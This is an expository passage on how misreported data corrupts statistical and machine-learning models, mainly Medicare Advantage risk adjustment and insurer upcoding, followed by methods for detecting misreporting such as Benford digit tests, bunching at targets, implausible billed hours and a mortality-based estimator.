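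Szuwalski and colleagues fitted curves relating catch to fleet power, first with the official Chinese catches and then with a reconstructed series that is generally lower. The second curve was lower, but it had much the same shape and levelled off at a similar amount of fishing, so advice about the size of the fleet would hardly change. One would expect this if officials exaggerated by a similar percentage each year. But the similarity is weak reassurance, because the researchers who built the reconstructed series scaled down the official one, using a ratio based on Watson and Pauly's estimates.

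### Satellite models of income

A developer can train a model to estimate a region's income from satellite images, which is useful where nobody collects economic data. If the labels are official GDP figures, they consist of true output *y* plus a distortion *v*, and with enough data the model's prediction for a place with image *x* approaches

E[*y* | *x*] + E[*v* | *x*],

where E[· | *x*] means the average among places with images like *x*. The model therefore learns whatever part of the distortion it can predict from the image, or from the location if that is also a feature.

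Suppose 20 regions all have a true output of 100. Ten report it honestly and ten report 115. If the images give no clue to which regions exaggerate, the model predicts 107.5 for all of them. If the exaggerating regions have a distinctive style of roof or shape of field, the model can predict 100 for one group and 115 for the other. The second model scores better when tested against official figures, but it has learned the exaggeration in full. It would predict 115 even for a village with the same style of roof where nobody had reported anything.

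Such a model is no longer much use as an independent check. Its predictions would match the official figures in every region, whereas the exaggerating regions' figures would still be 7.5 points above the less accurate model's predictions. Training on household surveys that officials can't alter would avoid the problem.

This is inferred from the algebra rather than measured. Liaoning revised its GDP by about 22%, so a researcher could test the inference by training the same model on the figures from before and after the revision and measuring how far its estimates fall in Liaoning and in places that look similar from above.

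### How strong the evidence is

| Case | Did reporters misreport for reward? | Did anyone fit a model to the data? | Did anyone measure the damage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive policing | Yes in some cities, alongside biased enforcement | Developers could use the records in nine jurisdictions; actual use is often unclear | No |
| Mortgages | Possibly, but the main explanation doesn't need it | Yes | Yes, though the cause is disputed |
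| Fish catches | Probably, by a disputed amount | The main error was in a published total; one later comparison fitted curves | Yes for the world trend, using an estimated correction |
| Satellite models of income | Yes for some official GDP figures | Assumed in the example | No, the damage is an inference |

The mortgage case is the best evidence that a change in incentives can ruin a model's predictions, but the weakest evidence that false records were the cause. In policing, manipulation is well documented, but its effect on a forecast has not been measured. The fisheries case has the best measurements after mortgages, but its correction depends on an equation that ignored how many boats were fishing.

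## What happens when a payment model is trained on records from the insurers it pays?

Of these cases, Medicare comes closest to connecting a reward, a model and a measured loss. It is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. In *traditional Medicare*, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. More than half of those eligible instead join a private plan under *Medicare Advantage*, and the government pays the insurer a fixed sum for each member. If the sum were the same for everybody, insurers would profit by avoiding sick people, so Medicare pays more for members with more diagnoses, which the insurers report.

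### From diagnoses to dollars

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, sets payments to insurers with a linear regression. The regression uses data on people in traditional Medicare to predict a person's spending over a year from their age, sex and similar characteristics and the conditions that doctors recorded the year before. *Considerations for implementing Medicare Advantage encounter data in risk adjustment* (Johnson, 2026), a presentation to the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, gives the example of a diabetes code that adds $1,727 to predicted spending. Average spending is $10,402, so the code's coefficient is 1,727/10,402 = 0.166. A person's coefficients add up to a *risk score*, and a score of 1 means average expected spending.

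CMS then applies these coefficients to the diagnoses that private insurers report. An insurer bids the amount for which it expects to cover its members. CMS compares the bid with a *benchmark*, which is based on what traditional Medicare spends on an average person in the county, multiplied by the members' average risk score. If the bid is lower, the insurer also receives part of the difference, mostly to spend on extra benefits. In Johnson's simplified figures, the bid is $900 a month, the benchmark is $1,000 and the insurer's part is 65%. With an average score of 1, the payment is

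$900 + 65% × (1 × $1,000 − $900) = $965.

Suppose the insurer adds enough diagnoses to raise the score to 1.1. CMS cuts every insurer's scores by 5.9% to allow for heavier coding, which leaves 1.035 and a payment of $988. The insurer gains $23 a month per member even though nobody's health has changed.

Most doctors in traditional Medicare earn the same whether or not they list every condition. The model is therefore trained largely on data from people with little stake in the diagnoses, but CMS applies it to data from insurers with a large stake in them. Insurers carry out health assessments of their members, often at home, and search medical files for diagnoses that doctors didn't send them, a practice known as chart review. According to KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity*, chart reviews sometimes use AI tools and raise the payments for one member in six. Fiedler (2026),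 an economist at the Brookings Institution, cites figures in which chart reviews and health assessments account for about half of the difference in coding in 2023.

*Coding intensity* is the number of diagnoses recorded for people of the same health. *Upcoding* is recording more diagnoses, or more serious ones, than a patient's condition warrants because they raise the payment. Heavy coding isn't necessarily false, since a chart review may find a real case of heart failure that a doctor never wrote on a bill. In a 2025 letter to CMS, Fiedler, writing for the Brookings Institution, pointed out that the gap in coding intensity between insurers and traditional Medicare looks much too large for invalid diagnoses to explain. The gap is therefore not an estimate of the misreporting rate.

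### The size of the gap

The commission Johnson addressed, the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), projects in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) that Medicare will pay insurers $76 billion (14%) more in 2026 than it would have spent on the same people in traditional Medicare. Coding intensity accounts for $22 billion. Another $57 billion comes from *favourable selection*, meaning that people who cost less than their risk scores predict are more likely to join private plans. Without these two effects, the insurers' members would have cost Medicare about $3 billion less than in traditional Medicare.

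Favourable selection can occur even when every record is accurate. Two people can have the same diabetes code, but the one who dislikes going to the doctor will cost less and may mind a private plan's restrictions less. About three quarters of the overpayment would remain if every diagnosis were correct and insurers coded exactly as doctors in traditional Medicare do. The selection estimate is less direct than the coding estimate, because MedPAC looks at what people cost before they left traditional Medicare and extrapolates to members who never switched. *Advancing the measurement of favorable selection in Medicare Advantage* uses insurers' records to compare members who switched with those who did not, and its estimate differs from MedPAC's.

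MedPAC projects that, because of coding, the insurers' members will have scores about 10% higher in 2026 than similar people in traditional Medicare. The 5.9% cut reduces this difference to about 4%. Coding varies widely between companies. In 2024, 16% of members were in plans where the cut exceeded the increase from extra coding, while eight insurers coded more than 20% above traditional Medicare.

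MedPAC's method compares people with the same demographic characteristics and attributes the whole remaining difference in scores to coding. The estimate is therefore too high if private plans attract people who are sicker than others of their age, and too low if they attract healthier people. MedPAC (2026) acknowledges this weakness in a separate summary. There is some evidence that private plans' members are not sicker. *Risk Adjustment in the Medicare Advantage Population Using Encounter Data* (Carlin, Feldman and Jung, 2026) reports that, in a large sample, these members had 5.2% higher recorded risk than people in traditional Medicare but used 20.7% less care. But insurers also restrict care, so low use doesn't prove good health.

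### A smaller estimate from CMS

Albanese, Aramanda and colleagues at CMS published a lower figure in January 2026. One of them, Klomp, is the director of Medicare, so the study is partly the agency's assessment of its own reform. Between 2024 and 2026, CMS phased in a new version of the risk model that drops about 2,000 diagnosis codes that insurers could easily add. Adler, Feyman and Ippolito (2026) explain in *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage* that the CMS team applied the new version to 2022 records. This roughly halved the coding gap, and 1.5 to 2 percentage points remained after the 5.9% cut.

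The disagreement with MedPAC is smaller than it looks, because both figures describe the gap left after the cut, while MedPAC's 10% is the gap before it. According to Arnold Ventures (2026), a foundation that supports the new model, CMS found the same gap as MedPAC when it used MedPAC's method for 2022. But the CMS study estimates what the new model would have paid on 2022 records, while MedPAC projects what the model will pay in 2026.

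Coding has grown since then. Scores in traditional Medicare rose by 1.8% a year from 2022 to 2025 under the new model, while CMS expects insurers' scores to rise by 2.5% in a year (*2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement*, 2026). If the gap widened by 0.7 points a year for four years, a remainder of 1.5 to 2 points in 2022 would become 4.3 to 4.8 points in 2026, slightly above MedPAC's estimate. The calculation is rough because some of the growth could come from changes in who joins, but it shows that both figures can be about right.

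Adler and colleagues add that the CMS study assumes insurers won't react to the new model. Insurers will probably look for codes that still raise their payments, so the study is likely to overstate how much the reform helps. Better Medicare Alliance (2026), an industry group, nevertheless used the lower figure against MedPAC, whose report it called "one data point among many". Even so, MedPAC estimates that the new model narrowed the gap by 2.9 points in each year of the phase-in. *Exposure to the new Medicare Advantage risk adjustment model varies across insurers* (Marr, Ryan and Meyers, 2026) found that the new model lowered scores by 5.8% on 2021 data, with large differences between insurers.

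### Separating coding from health

Any comparison of insurers' scores with traditional Medicare's can confuse heavier coding with sicker members. *Upcoding or Selection?* (Geruso and Layton, 2016) avoids this problem by using the average score of everyone in a county, whether they have traditional Medicare or a private plan. When people switch from traditional Medicare to private plans, the average within each group can change because its members have changed. The county still has the same people, so its overall average should change only if switching itself alters their scores.

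Suppose a county's residents would have an average score of 1 under traditional coding, and private insurers raise the scores of whoever joins by 6.4%. The county's average is 1.0128 when private plans cover 20% of residents and 1.0192 when they cover 30%. It rises by 0.0064 whether the people who switched to private plans were healthy or sick.

Geruso and Layton found almost exactly this pattern after 2006, when private enrolment grew quickly and by different amounts in different counties. A rise of 10 percentage points in the private share went with a rise of 0.64 points in the county's average score, so insurers' coding raised a member's score by about 6.4%. In plans owned by doctors or hospitals the increase was 16%, presumably because an owner can influence what its doctors write more easily than an outside insurer can. The average score in a market would rise by 6.4% if 39% of the people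 in it became diabetic.

They also followed a small group of people in Massachusetts as they turned 65. Those who chose traditional Medicare had similar scores before and after, while those who joined a private plan had a sudden jump in diagnoses that year.

The county design assumes that residents' true health does not change along with the private share. It could also overstate the difference slightly, because doctors who learn to code heavily for private plans may do the same for their other patients. That would also raise the county's average, and the method would attribute the whole rise to people who moved to private plans. Geruso and Layton call their result upcoding, but it includes valid extra diagnoses as well as false ones.

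### Refitting the model to insurers' records

If private insurers report more diagnoses than doctors in traditional Medicare do, one obvious remedy is to estimate the payment model's coefficients from the insurers' own records. An exaggerated feature can still predict well as long as people keep exaggerating in the same way, as with the lender's model of stated income. CMS (2025) said in January that it was working on a model based on insurers' records and could phase it in from 2027.

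CMS reasonably argued that insurers' records were "likely a better predictor of relative costs" in private plans, which treat some illnesses differently. Carlin and colleagues later found support for this when they fitted the risk model to a sample of insurers' records from 2016 to 2022. The coefficient for rheumatoid arthritis was much lower than in traditional Medicare, probably because private plans switched sooner to cheap versions of expensive drugs. A model fitted to traditional Medicare therefore overstates what these patients cost an insurer, even if every diagnosis is right. CMS also expected refitting to "remove the need" for the 5.9% cut.

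Fiedler's 2025 letter disputes that second claim with a simple model. It has one diagnosis, and people cost the same and are equally healthy under both kinds of cover. Let *τ*₁ be the spending that the risk model predicts for someone with the diagnosis and *τ*₀ its prediction for someone without it. Let *p*ₘ be the share of people who have the diagnosis on record with private insurers, and *p*ₜ the share who would have it on record in traditional Medicare. The average overpayment per member is

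(*τ*₁ − *τ*₀) × (*p*ₘ − *p*ₜ).

As long as insurers record more diagnoses and a diagnosis raises predicted spending, both brackets are positive and Medicare overpays. Refitting the model changes only the first bracket and can make it larger.

In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 20 would have the diagnosis on record in traditional Medicare. Private insurers record it for the same 20 and ten others, so the second bracket is 10%. Truly costly people spend $20,000 a year and everyone else spends $5,000.

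Suppose the extra ten are healthy people who spend $5,000 each. A model fitted to traditional Medicare predicts spending of $20,000 for someone with the diagnosis and $5,000 for someone without it, so the overpayment is 10% of the $15,000 difference, or $1,500 per person. In the insurers' records, 30 people have the diagnosis and spend $15,000 on average. Refitting the model to these records therefore cuts the added cost of the diagnosis to $10,000 and the overpayment to $1,000 per person.

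Now suppose the extra ten really are costly people, but doctors in traditional Medicare failed to record their diagnosis. In traditional Medicare's records, they are among the 80 people without the diagnosis, and they raise that group's average spending to $6,875. The diagnosis then adds $13,125, and the overpayment is $1,312.50. In the insurers' records, all the costly people have the diagnosis and no one else does, so it adds the full $15,000. Refitting the model on the insurers' records makes it more accurate but raises the overpayment to $1,500.

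| Spending of the extra ten | Overpayment, model fitted to traditional Medicare | Overpayment, model refitted to insurers' records |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $1,500 | $1,000 |
| $12,500 | $1,406.25 | $1,250 |
| $20,000 | $1,312.50 | $1,500 |

In this example, the two models overpay equally if the extra ten people spend about $15,900 each. Refitting reduces the overpayment if they spend less than that. The break-even amount is well above the midpoint of $12,500 because ten newcomers change the average of a group of 30 much more than their departure changes the average of a group of 80.

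Medicare still overpays the insurers even though the refitted model predicts their costs correctly. If the extra ten are healthy, average spending is $8,000, which is also the model's average prediction for people in private plans. But CMS must use the same model to score people in traditional Medicare, because it calculates the benchmark from their spending and scores. Those people have fewer diagnoses on record, so the model predicts only $7,000 for them. This makes them look $1,000 healthier than the insurers' members when they aren't, and Medicare pays the insurers for the apparent difference.

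### Which way refitting would go

Fiedler thinks the truth lies between the two extremes. Some added diagnoses are invalid or mild, but many are real and probably predict higher spending. Carlin and colleagues' results suggest that refitting would reduce the overpayment for several common conditions. Morbid obesity was 88% more common in insurers' records than in traditional Medicare, and its coefficient was much lower when they fitted the model to those records. For irregular heart rhythms, where recorded prevalence differed by less than 5%, the two coefficients were almost identical. We would expect this pattern if the people insurers add are healthier than those doctors already record. The researchers couldn't fully separate this effect from differences in how insurers treat patients.

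Their refitted model also lowered insurers' average score by 8.9%, but Medicare wouldn't save 8.9%. Part of the fall comes from dividing by the insurers' own average spending. If CMS used the model for everybody, scores in traditional Medicare would also fall, which would raise the benchmark. In Johnson's example, a private plan scores 1 in a county where traditional Medicare averages 0.909. The benchmark rises from $1,000 to $1,100 and the payment from $988 to $1,030.

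The payment rises in that illustration only because CMS no longer applies the 5.9% cut. The law requires the cut only until CMS bases its model on insurers' data on diagnoses, costs and use, and CMS had indicated that it would then end the cut. Fiedler warns that if CMS wanted to keep a cut after refitting the model, it would have to justify the size statistically and might face a lawsuit over its power to impose one.

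In the example with 100 people, refitting the model and losing the cut increases overpayment even in the case where refitting helps. If the extra ten people are healthy, today's model with the cut overpays by about $940 per person, and the refitted model without the cut overpays by $1,000. If the extra ten are truly costly, the overpayment rises from about $675 to $1,500. The example assumes 50% more diagnoses in the insurers' records, far more than the real gap, so the direction of the change is more informative than the amounts.

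CMS could eliminate the average effect of coding by scoring insurers' members with a model fitted to insurers' records, scoring everyone else with a model fitted to traditional Medicare data, and setting the average score in each group to 1. In Johnson's illustration, the payment falls to $965, the amount without extra coding. But CMS would be assuming that both groups are equally healthy on average, so insurers' average payment wouldn't rise if they began to attract sicker people. Johnson expects this error to be small at first but warns that it could grow.

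### What refitting does to honest insurers

Separate models still leave insurers with a reason to add diagnoses, because each company's payment depends on how its coding compares with its competitors'. Suppose two insurers each have 100 members, 20 of whom are truly costly. One records the diagnosis for only those 20, while the other also records it for 20 healthy members. The 60 members with the diagnosis spend $15,000 on average, so the refitted model predicts that amount for each of them and $5,000 for everyone else. The heavy coder receives $9,000 a member and the honest insurer $7,000, although both have true costs of $8,000. Total payments equal total costs, but the honest insurer loses an average of $1,000 a member.

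Like a payment model trained on insurers' records, any model retrained on reports it rewards will absorb the average exaggeration in them. This can correct its average prediction for the people who supplied the data, but those who exaggerate more than average still gain, and those who report honestly now lose. Comparisons with people outside the training data can become less accurate. If the extra reports carry real information, retraining can also increase the reward for each one.

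Refitting does limit the overpayment when insurers add many false diagnoses. If they add the diagnosis to 40 healthy people in the 100-person example, rather than ten, a model fitted to traditional Medicare overpays by $6,000 per person. A refitted model overpays by only $2,000, because each diagnosis now adds $5,000 to predicted spending instead of $15,000. But the refitted model also predicts only $10,000 for a sick patient who costs $20,000, so insurers again have a reason to avoid sick people, which the risk model was supposed to prevent.

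Training the model on insurers' records would also give insurers influence over the label, which is the spending the model learns to predict. The spending figures now come from claims that traditional Medicare paid. Under the proposal, insurers would report both the diagnoses and the services from which CMS calculates spending. Their records are incomplete and omit flat monthly fees that some insurers pay to doctors. A large insurer might gain by reporting services most thoroughly for conditions common among its own members. Nobody has observed this, since CMS has never paid insurers with such a model.

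### The decision for 2027

For 2027, CMS proposed refitting its existing model to newer records from traditional Medicare, then postponed the change to give insurers more time to adjust. CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026) keeps the coefficients estimated from 2018 diagnoses and 2019 spending, and leaves a model based on insurers' records for future consideration. It also keeps the 5.9% cut, which CMS calls sufficient. The law allows a larger cut, but CMS has never made one. In a 2026 letter, Fiedler proposes that CMS publish its method for choosing the cut, so that an inadequate cut would be harder to defend.

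CMS decided to ignore most diagnoses from chart reviews that insurers can't link to a specific medical visit. It expects this to lower payments by about 1.5%. Fiedler (2026), in *Comments on the 2027 Medicare Part C and D Advance Notice*, expects a smaller effect, because insurers can often find a visit to attach the diagnosis to or persuade the doctor to report it directly. Researchers are also looking for ways to identify the heaviest coders, and have tested one, a causal estimator, on Medicare claims.

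Under a more radical proposal, Medicare would ignore diagnoses and infer a member's health from the care they receive. In a 2026 letter, Fiedler argues that insurers would then have a reason to provide unnecessary care that raised their payments. The records of that care would be accurate, but Medicare would have replaced some misreporting with unnecessary care, which could waste more money and might also harm patients. Fiedler sees more promise in adding to the model a few services that doctors are unlikely to provide without good reason.

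Even the traditional Medicare records have become less neutral. Some doctors in traditional Medicare now belong to groups with their own financial incentive to record diagnoses, and others may carry over coding habits from private plans. Carlin and colleagues found that recorded morbid obesity in traditional Medicare grew by 53% over their study period, while national health surveys showed an increase of about 26% over a similar period. When CMS tested its proposed update, heavier coding in traditional Medicare was the main reason the coefficients differed from the old ones. The coefficient for lung conditions, for example, fell by 14%. A model fitted to the old records misses changes in treatment and prices since 2019, but newer records contain more of the coding that CMS is trying to correct for.

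## Can misreporting be detected from the data?

Medicare knows that insurers report more diagnoses than doctors in traditional Medicare do, but not how many of the extra ones are false. Auditors could find out by checking files one at a time, but this is very expensive, so researchers have looked for signs of misreporting in the data. Some of their methods use only the reports, so they rely on strong assumptions about what honest reports look like. Others use outside information, such as how long a medical procedure takes or which patients died.

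### Digits

In many collections of numbers, low first digits are much more common than high ones. According to Benford's law, the probability that a number starts with the digit *d* is log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), which is 30.1% for 1 and 4.6% for 9. A quantity that grows at a steady percentage rate has to double to get from 1 to 2 but grow by only an eighth to get from 8 to 9, so it spends more time with a low first digit. People who invent numbers rarely reproduce this pattern.

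In *Detecting Corruption* (2025), Ensminger and Leder-Luis tested the reports from a World Bank project that paid for schools, wells and goats in Kenya's arid districts. They examined the digits after the first in more than 4,300 reported expenditures and in the reported numbers of participants. In eight of the eleven districts, both sets of digits departed clearly from Benford's law. Across all the districts, officials used 2 and 8 too often and 1 and 9 too rarely.

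The same digit preferences appear in African censuses when older people guess their ages, so an official who honestly guessed the attendance at a training session could also produce them. Ensminger and Leder-Luis therefore checked whether the errors were profitable. High digits were too common in the ten-thousands place, where each unit was worth about $150, and became less common towards the ones place. An honest guesser has no reason to favour high digits where they are worth the most money. Ensminger and Leder-Luis left 0 and 5 out of both tests because people often round numbers innocently.

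World Bank auditors had separately examined 28,000 of the project's transactions and classed 66% as suspicious. Districts that failed more of the digit tests also had more suspicious transactions. This supports the digit tests, but only five districts appear in both studies. The comparison also provides little evidence about whether the tests would detect milder misreporting, because the project had so much fraud.

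Digit tests have a poor record with elections. Honest vote counts needn't follow Benford's law. If every polling station has about 1,000 voters and two candidates are nearly level, for example, most counts will start with 4 or 5. Analysts usually test the second digit instead. Deckert, Myagkov and Ordeshook (2011), in *Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud*, tried Benford's law on simulated elections and on real ones in Ukraine and Russia, where other evidence indicated how much fraud to expect. The law detected fraud about as well as a coin toss, and fraud sometimes moved the counts closer to the law. Walter Mebane, a leading proponent of the second-digit test, objected in *Comment on "Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud"* that the paper used the wrong level of aggregation and an unrealistic simulation, but he also called the usefulness of such tests an open question.

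Digit tests are poorly suited to most training sets. Yes-or-no labels have no digits to test. The tests also detect invented numbers much better than proportional exaggeration. If a set of numbers follows Benford's law, so does the same set multiplied by 1.35, so the tests would miss a government that overstates every figure by 35%.

Large datasets also cause false alarms. Suppose 30.6% of honest figures start with 1 instead of the expected 30.1%. A test would rarely detect the difference in 1,000 records, but in a million it is about eleven standard errors. *Severe testing of Benford's law* (2022) describes this sensitivity to sample size as a common criticism of the usual tests. Analysts can measure the size of the deviation instead of its statistical significance, but in small datasets chance alone can produce a large deviation.

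Careful cheats can also pass the simplest tests. *Robust inference under Benford's law* (2025) describes traders whose declared values follow Benford's law in their first digits but look highly suspicious on tests designed to detect subtler manipulation.

### Piling up at a target

When a reward depends on reaching a target, an analyst can look for missing reports just below the target and extra reports at it. In the earlier example with a growth target of 8%, eleven regions reported exactly 8.0% and none reported 7.0 to 7.9%. Elsewhere, one region reported each tenth of a point. An analyst who extends that pattern to the target would expect one report of 8.0% and conclude that ten of the eleven are false, but would not know which ten.

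*The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to New York's Regents exams, which students take to graduate from high school. Teachers used to grade the exams at their students' own schools, and far more scores than expected fell just above the pass marks. The paper estimates that teachers inflated about 40% of the scores near those marks. The state then stopped schools from re-grading near misses, and later from grading their own students. The excess disappeared, which is strong evidence that grading had caused it. Teachers apparently inflated scores more to help their students than to benefit themselves.

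Marathon times show the same pattern without any false records. Allen, Dechow and colleagues (2017), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, found clusters just under four hours and other round numbers in almost ten million finishing times. Race organisers time the runners, and the runners speed up to beat the round number. A cluster is therefore suspicious only if reporters couldn't have adjusted the true figure so precisely. Runners can adjust theirs by checking a watch, and a governor can similarly change the true figure by rushing construction through in December. Students can't aim for one particular exam mark, so a cluster in exam marks is more suspicious.

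This method can work on a training set if the developer has the original numbers, but not if the records show only whether each region met its target. It also misses reporters who gain a little from every extra point, since they have no reason to stop at any particular figure.

### Series that are too smooth

Officials may also exaggerate growth in bad years and understate it in good ones. Suppose a province's true growth varies around 8% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and its governor always reports a figure halfway between the truth and 8%. The reports then have a standard deviation of 1 point. If growth is normally distributed and independent from year to year, accurate reports would have a standard deviation that low over ten years only about 1% of the time.

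It is hard to know how much honest figures would vary. Nakamura, Steinsson and Liu (2016), in *Are Chinese Growth and Inflation Too Smooth?*, estimated this from household spending. Richer households spend a smaller share of their budget on food, so an unexpectedly fast fall in that share suggests that official statistics understate growth in living standards. They concluded that China's official figures were a smoothed version of reality, with reported growth too low in the 1990s and too high in the 2000s. The smoothness of the official figures would not have established this without the spending data.

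Honest reports can look suspicious, and hedge fund returns are probably an example. Getmansky, Lo and Makarov (2004), in *An Econometric Model of Serial Correlation and Illiquidity in Hedge Fund Returns*, found that many funds report returns that follow the previous month's too closely. The most likely explanation was that these funds own assets that rarely trade. Managers have to estimate what such assets are worth, and even honest estimates lag behind real changes in value.

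A smoothness test needs a long series from each reporter, which many training sets lack. It also can't detect a governor who adds two points every year, because the reports vary exactly as much as the true figures.

### More hours than a week contains

Knowing what is physically possible helps detect misreporting. Fang and Gong (2017), in *Detecting Potential Overbilling in Medicare Reimbursement via Hours Worked*, calculated how many hours doctors in traditional Medicare would have needed to provide all the services they billed. An office visit by a new patient, for example, had five billing codes, ranging from a 10-minute visit that paid about $31 in 2012 to a 60-minute visit that paid about $146. A doctor who bills every short visit as a long one will claim an implausible number of hours.

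Fang and Gong estimated physicians' hours by multiplying the number of each service they billed by the time it should take. For 2012, they found 2,292 physicians whose claims implied more than 100 hours a week on these patients alone, or 2.7% of those whose claims implied at least 20 hours. For about 600 physicians, the claims implied more than 168 hours, the total in a week.

Many of these hours came from the way the data count services. Matsumoto, an economist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, gave an example in a comment also titled *Detecting Potential Overbilling in Medicare Reimbursement via Hours Worked* (2020). Some practitioners who look after a patient for 90 days after cataract surgery enter the number of days as the number of services, so Fang and Gong's method counted the follow-up care as 90 operations. When two doctors shared an operation, the method also gave each of them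 the full time. Matsumoto adjusted for these problems and for errors in the time estimates, using a 5% sample of Medicare patients, and the number of suspicious physicians fell by more than half.

In their reply (2020), Fang and Gong acknowledged the overcounting but argued that Matsumoto's estimate of it was noisy and biased. Their appendix corrects only the time estimates, which reduces the number for 2012 to 1,845. Optometrists make up 31% of that group but under 3% of the physicians in the comparison. Nearly all claims for follow-up care alone concern eye procedures, so miscounting probably explains many of these cases, although some optometrists may also have overbilled.

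The standard times may themselves be misreported. As Matsumoto explains, many come from surveys of physicians, who have a reason to exaggerate because Medicare pays more for services that take longer. If a procedure has a standard time of an hour but takes 40 minutes, a doctor who honestly bills for 70 of them a week appears to work 70 hours instead of about 47.

The test also misses a doctor who works 30 hours and bills for 60, so it is better for choosing whom to audit than for estimating a misreporting rate. Developers could use similar limits on their own data to flag, for example, someone who grades 500 long documents in an hour and so hasn't read them. These limits would not catch someone who reads every document and then grades it falsely.

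### When an independent check is valid

An independent check, such as a satellite reading or a household survey, can reveal exaggeration even when the reported figures are physically possible. But the comparison is valid only if the check relates to the truth in the same way for honest and suspect reporters. Martinez's finding about autocracies' growth, for example, would be wrong if the same growth produced less extra light in autocracies than elsewhere.

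Suppose light grows by 1% for every 1% of true economic growth in the honest regions, but by only 0.8% in a region that is installing dimmer street lamps. If that region's economy grows by 5% and it reports 5%, its light grows by only 4%. An analyst who applies the honest regions' relationship would then estimate growth of 4% and wrongly accuse the region of overstating its growth by a quarter.

A check can also fail because reporters learn to influence it, as may have happened with China's electricity figures. It can fail, too, if it was built from the suspect reports, as when a model that estimates GDP from satellite data is trained on official GDP figures.

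As with the vaccination reports, a change that coincides with a new reward is better evidence of misreporting than a permanent gap. If the region with dimmer lamps has always reported 1.25 times the growth its lights predict, and the ratio rises to 1.4 when its governor is first offered a bonus, reported growth has risen by 12% relative to the prediction. The analyst must still assume that nothing else changed the relationship that year, and can't detect exaggeration that began before the bonus. It helps to look at a similar figure that nobody has a reason to misreport, as Eckhouse did with murders and car thefts.

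Even a valid check may show only that a region's total is too high. Training a model on individual records would also require knowing which records are false, or how false records differ from true ones.

### When a diagnosis stops predicting death

Adding a disease to a healthy person's medical record doesn't make that person more likely to die. Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification*, used this fact to estimate how many of an insurer's diagnoses are false. Their method needs an outcome that the disease affects, such as death, and a second dataset from a setting where nobody had a reason to misreport. It has four steps:

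1. In the honest dataset, estimate how much the diagnosis raises the risk of death for each kind of person, defined by age, sex, race and earlier diagnoses.
2. Average these increases over the people for whom the insurer reported the diagnosis. The result, *τ*′, is the effect the diagnosis should have if every report is true.
3. In the insurer's own data, estimate how much higher the risk of death is for people with the diagnosis than for similar people without it, averaged over the same group. Call this *τ*.
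4. Average the increases from step 1 over the people for whom the insurer did not report the diagnosis. Call this *δ*′. It estimates how much the disease would have raised the risk for people with a false diagnosis, if they had really had it.

The misreporting rate, the share of reported diagnoses that are false, is then

(*τ*′ − *τ*) / *δ*′.

Suppose 30% of people with a disease die within the year, compared with 5% of similar people without it, so a true diagnosis raises the risk of death by 25 percentage points. If a fifth of an insurer's reported diagnoses are false, 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25% of the people reported to have the disease die, only 20 points more than among people without it. The formula gives (25 − 20)/25 = 20%, which is the share of reported diagnoses that are false.

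The estimate stays the same if the insurer prevents some cases of the disease. Fewer members then have it, but those who do still face an extra risk of 25 points. Comparing diagnosis rates would mix the two effects, since a drop from prevention could hide a rise from false diagnoses. The formula assumes that insurers never hide a true diagnosis and that they assign false diagnoses to healthy people at random.

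Zapzalka and colleagues first tested the method on simulated loan applications in which some applicants lied about having a job. The method recovered the true misreporting rate regardless of how many applicants had really found work. This was a favourable test because the simulation met the method's assumptions.

The real test used about 870,000 people who stayed in traditional Medicare as the honest dataset, and about 167,000 who switched to a private insurer in 2019. The switchers' earlier diagnoses dated from before the insurers had any influence over their records. Two diagnoses that don't affect payments, delirium and fluid or air around the lungs, served as a control, and their estimated misreporting rates were within two percentage points of zero and not statistically significant. Two diagnoses that raise payments had clearly positive rates: 15% for metastatic cancer and acute leukaemia,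 and 17% for malnutrition.

The results are less clear across all eight paid diagnoses that were common enough, and had a large enough effect on death, for Zapzalka and colleagues to test. Four had rates significantly above zero. They also estimated the cancer rate separately for each of the four largest insurers and for all the smaller ones combined, and it was significantly above zero for two of these five groups.

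The main weakness is the assumption that, after adjusting for recorded characteristics, a disease raises the risk of death equally in both datasets. If an insurer's better care cut deaths among sick members from 30% to 25%, the formula would give a misreporting rate of 20% even if every diagnosis were true. Real but mild cases that other doctors would have missed cause the same problem. If the fifth of diagnoses that were false in the example were instead mild cases with a 10% risk of death, the formula would give 16%. Insurers look for such cases, so some of the apparent misreporting may be thorough diagnosis.

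People with advanced cancer who feel well enough to change insurers may also live longer than those who don't change. The control diagnoses only partly address this concern, because delirium often comes on suddenly. Many patients would have chosen their insurer before they had it, while someone with cancer may already know about it when choosing.

The method also works well only if the disease strongly affects the outcome. If the error in *τ*′ − *τ* is 2 points, the misreporting rate is uncertain by 8 points when *δ*′ is 25, but by 40 points when *δ*′ is 5. Deaths within a year are therefore of little use for detecting misreporting of a diagnosis that rarely kills so quickly, even if insurers often add it falsely.

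### False records that look normal

Fraud investigators often use anomaly detection, which looks for records unlike the rest. Zapzalka and colleagues tried one version, a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around honest records and flags those outside it. It failed on both the loan and the Medicare data. In the loan simulation, its estimate of the misreporting rate hardly changed when the true rate did, because the false records looked plausible. Similarly, most people with a serious diagnosis survive the year, so a healthy person with a false diagnosis looks much like a real patient who survived.

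Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, add that misreporting may be so common that it looks normal. They wanted to find the worst offenders without an honest dataset. In their model, an insurer whose members truly have a disease at rate *d*\* reports the rate *d* that maximises

*R*(*d*) − *λ* · *c*(*d* − *d*\*),

where *R* is the payment, *c* is the cost of exaggerating, and *λ* measures how strongly that cost deters the insurer. If *R*(*d*) = *d* and *c* is the square of the exaggeration, the insurer adds 1/(2*λ*) to the true rate.

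In their example, 5% of one insurer's members are ill and *λ* is 10, so it reports 10%. Another insurer, with 12% of its members ill and a *λ* of 30, is harder to tempt and reports about 14%. An auditor who investigated the insurer with the higher reported rate would investigate the more honest one. Without the true rates, nobody can calculate *λ* from the reports, because a reported 10% could be entirely honest or mostly invented.

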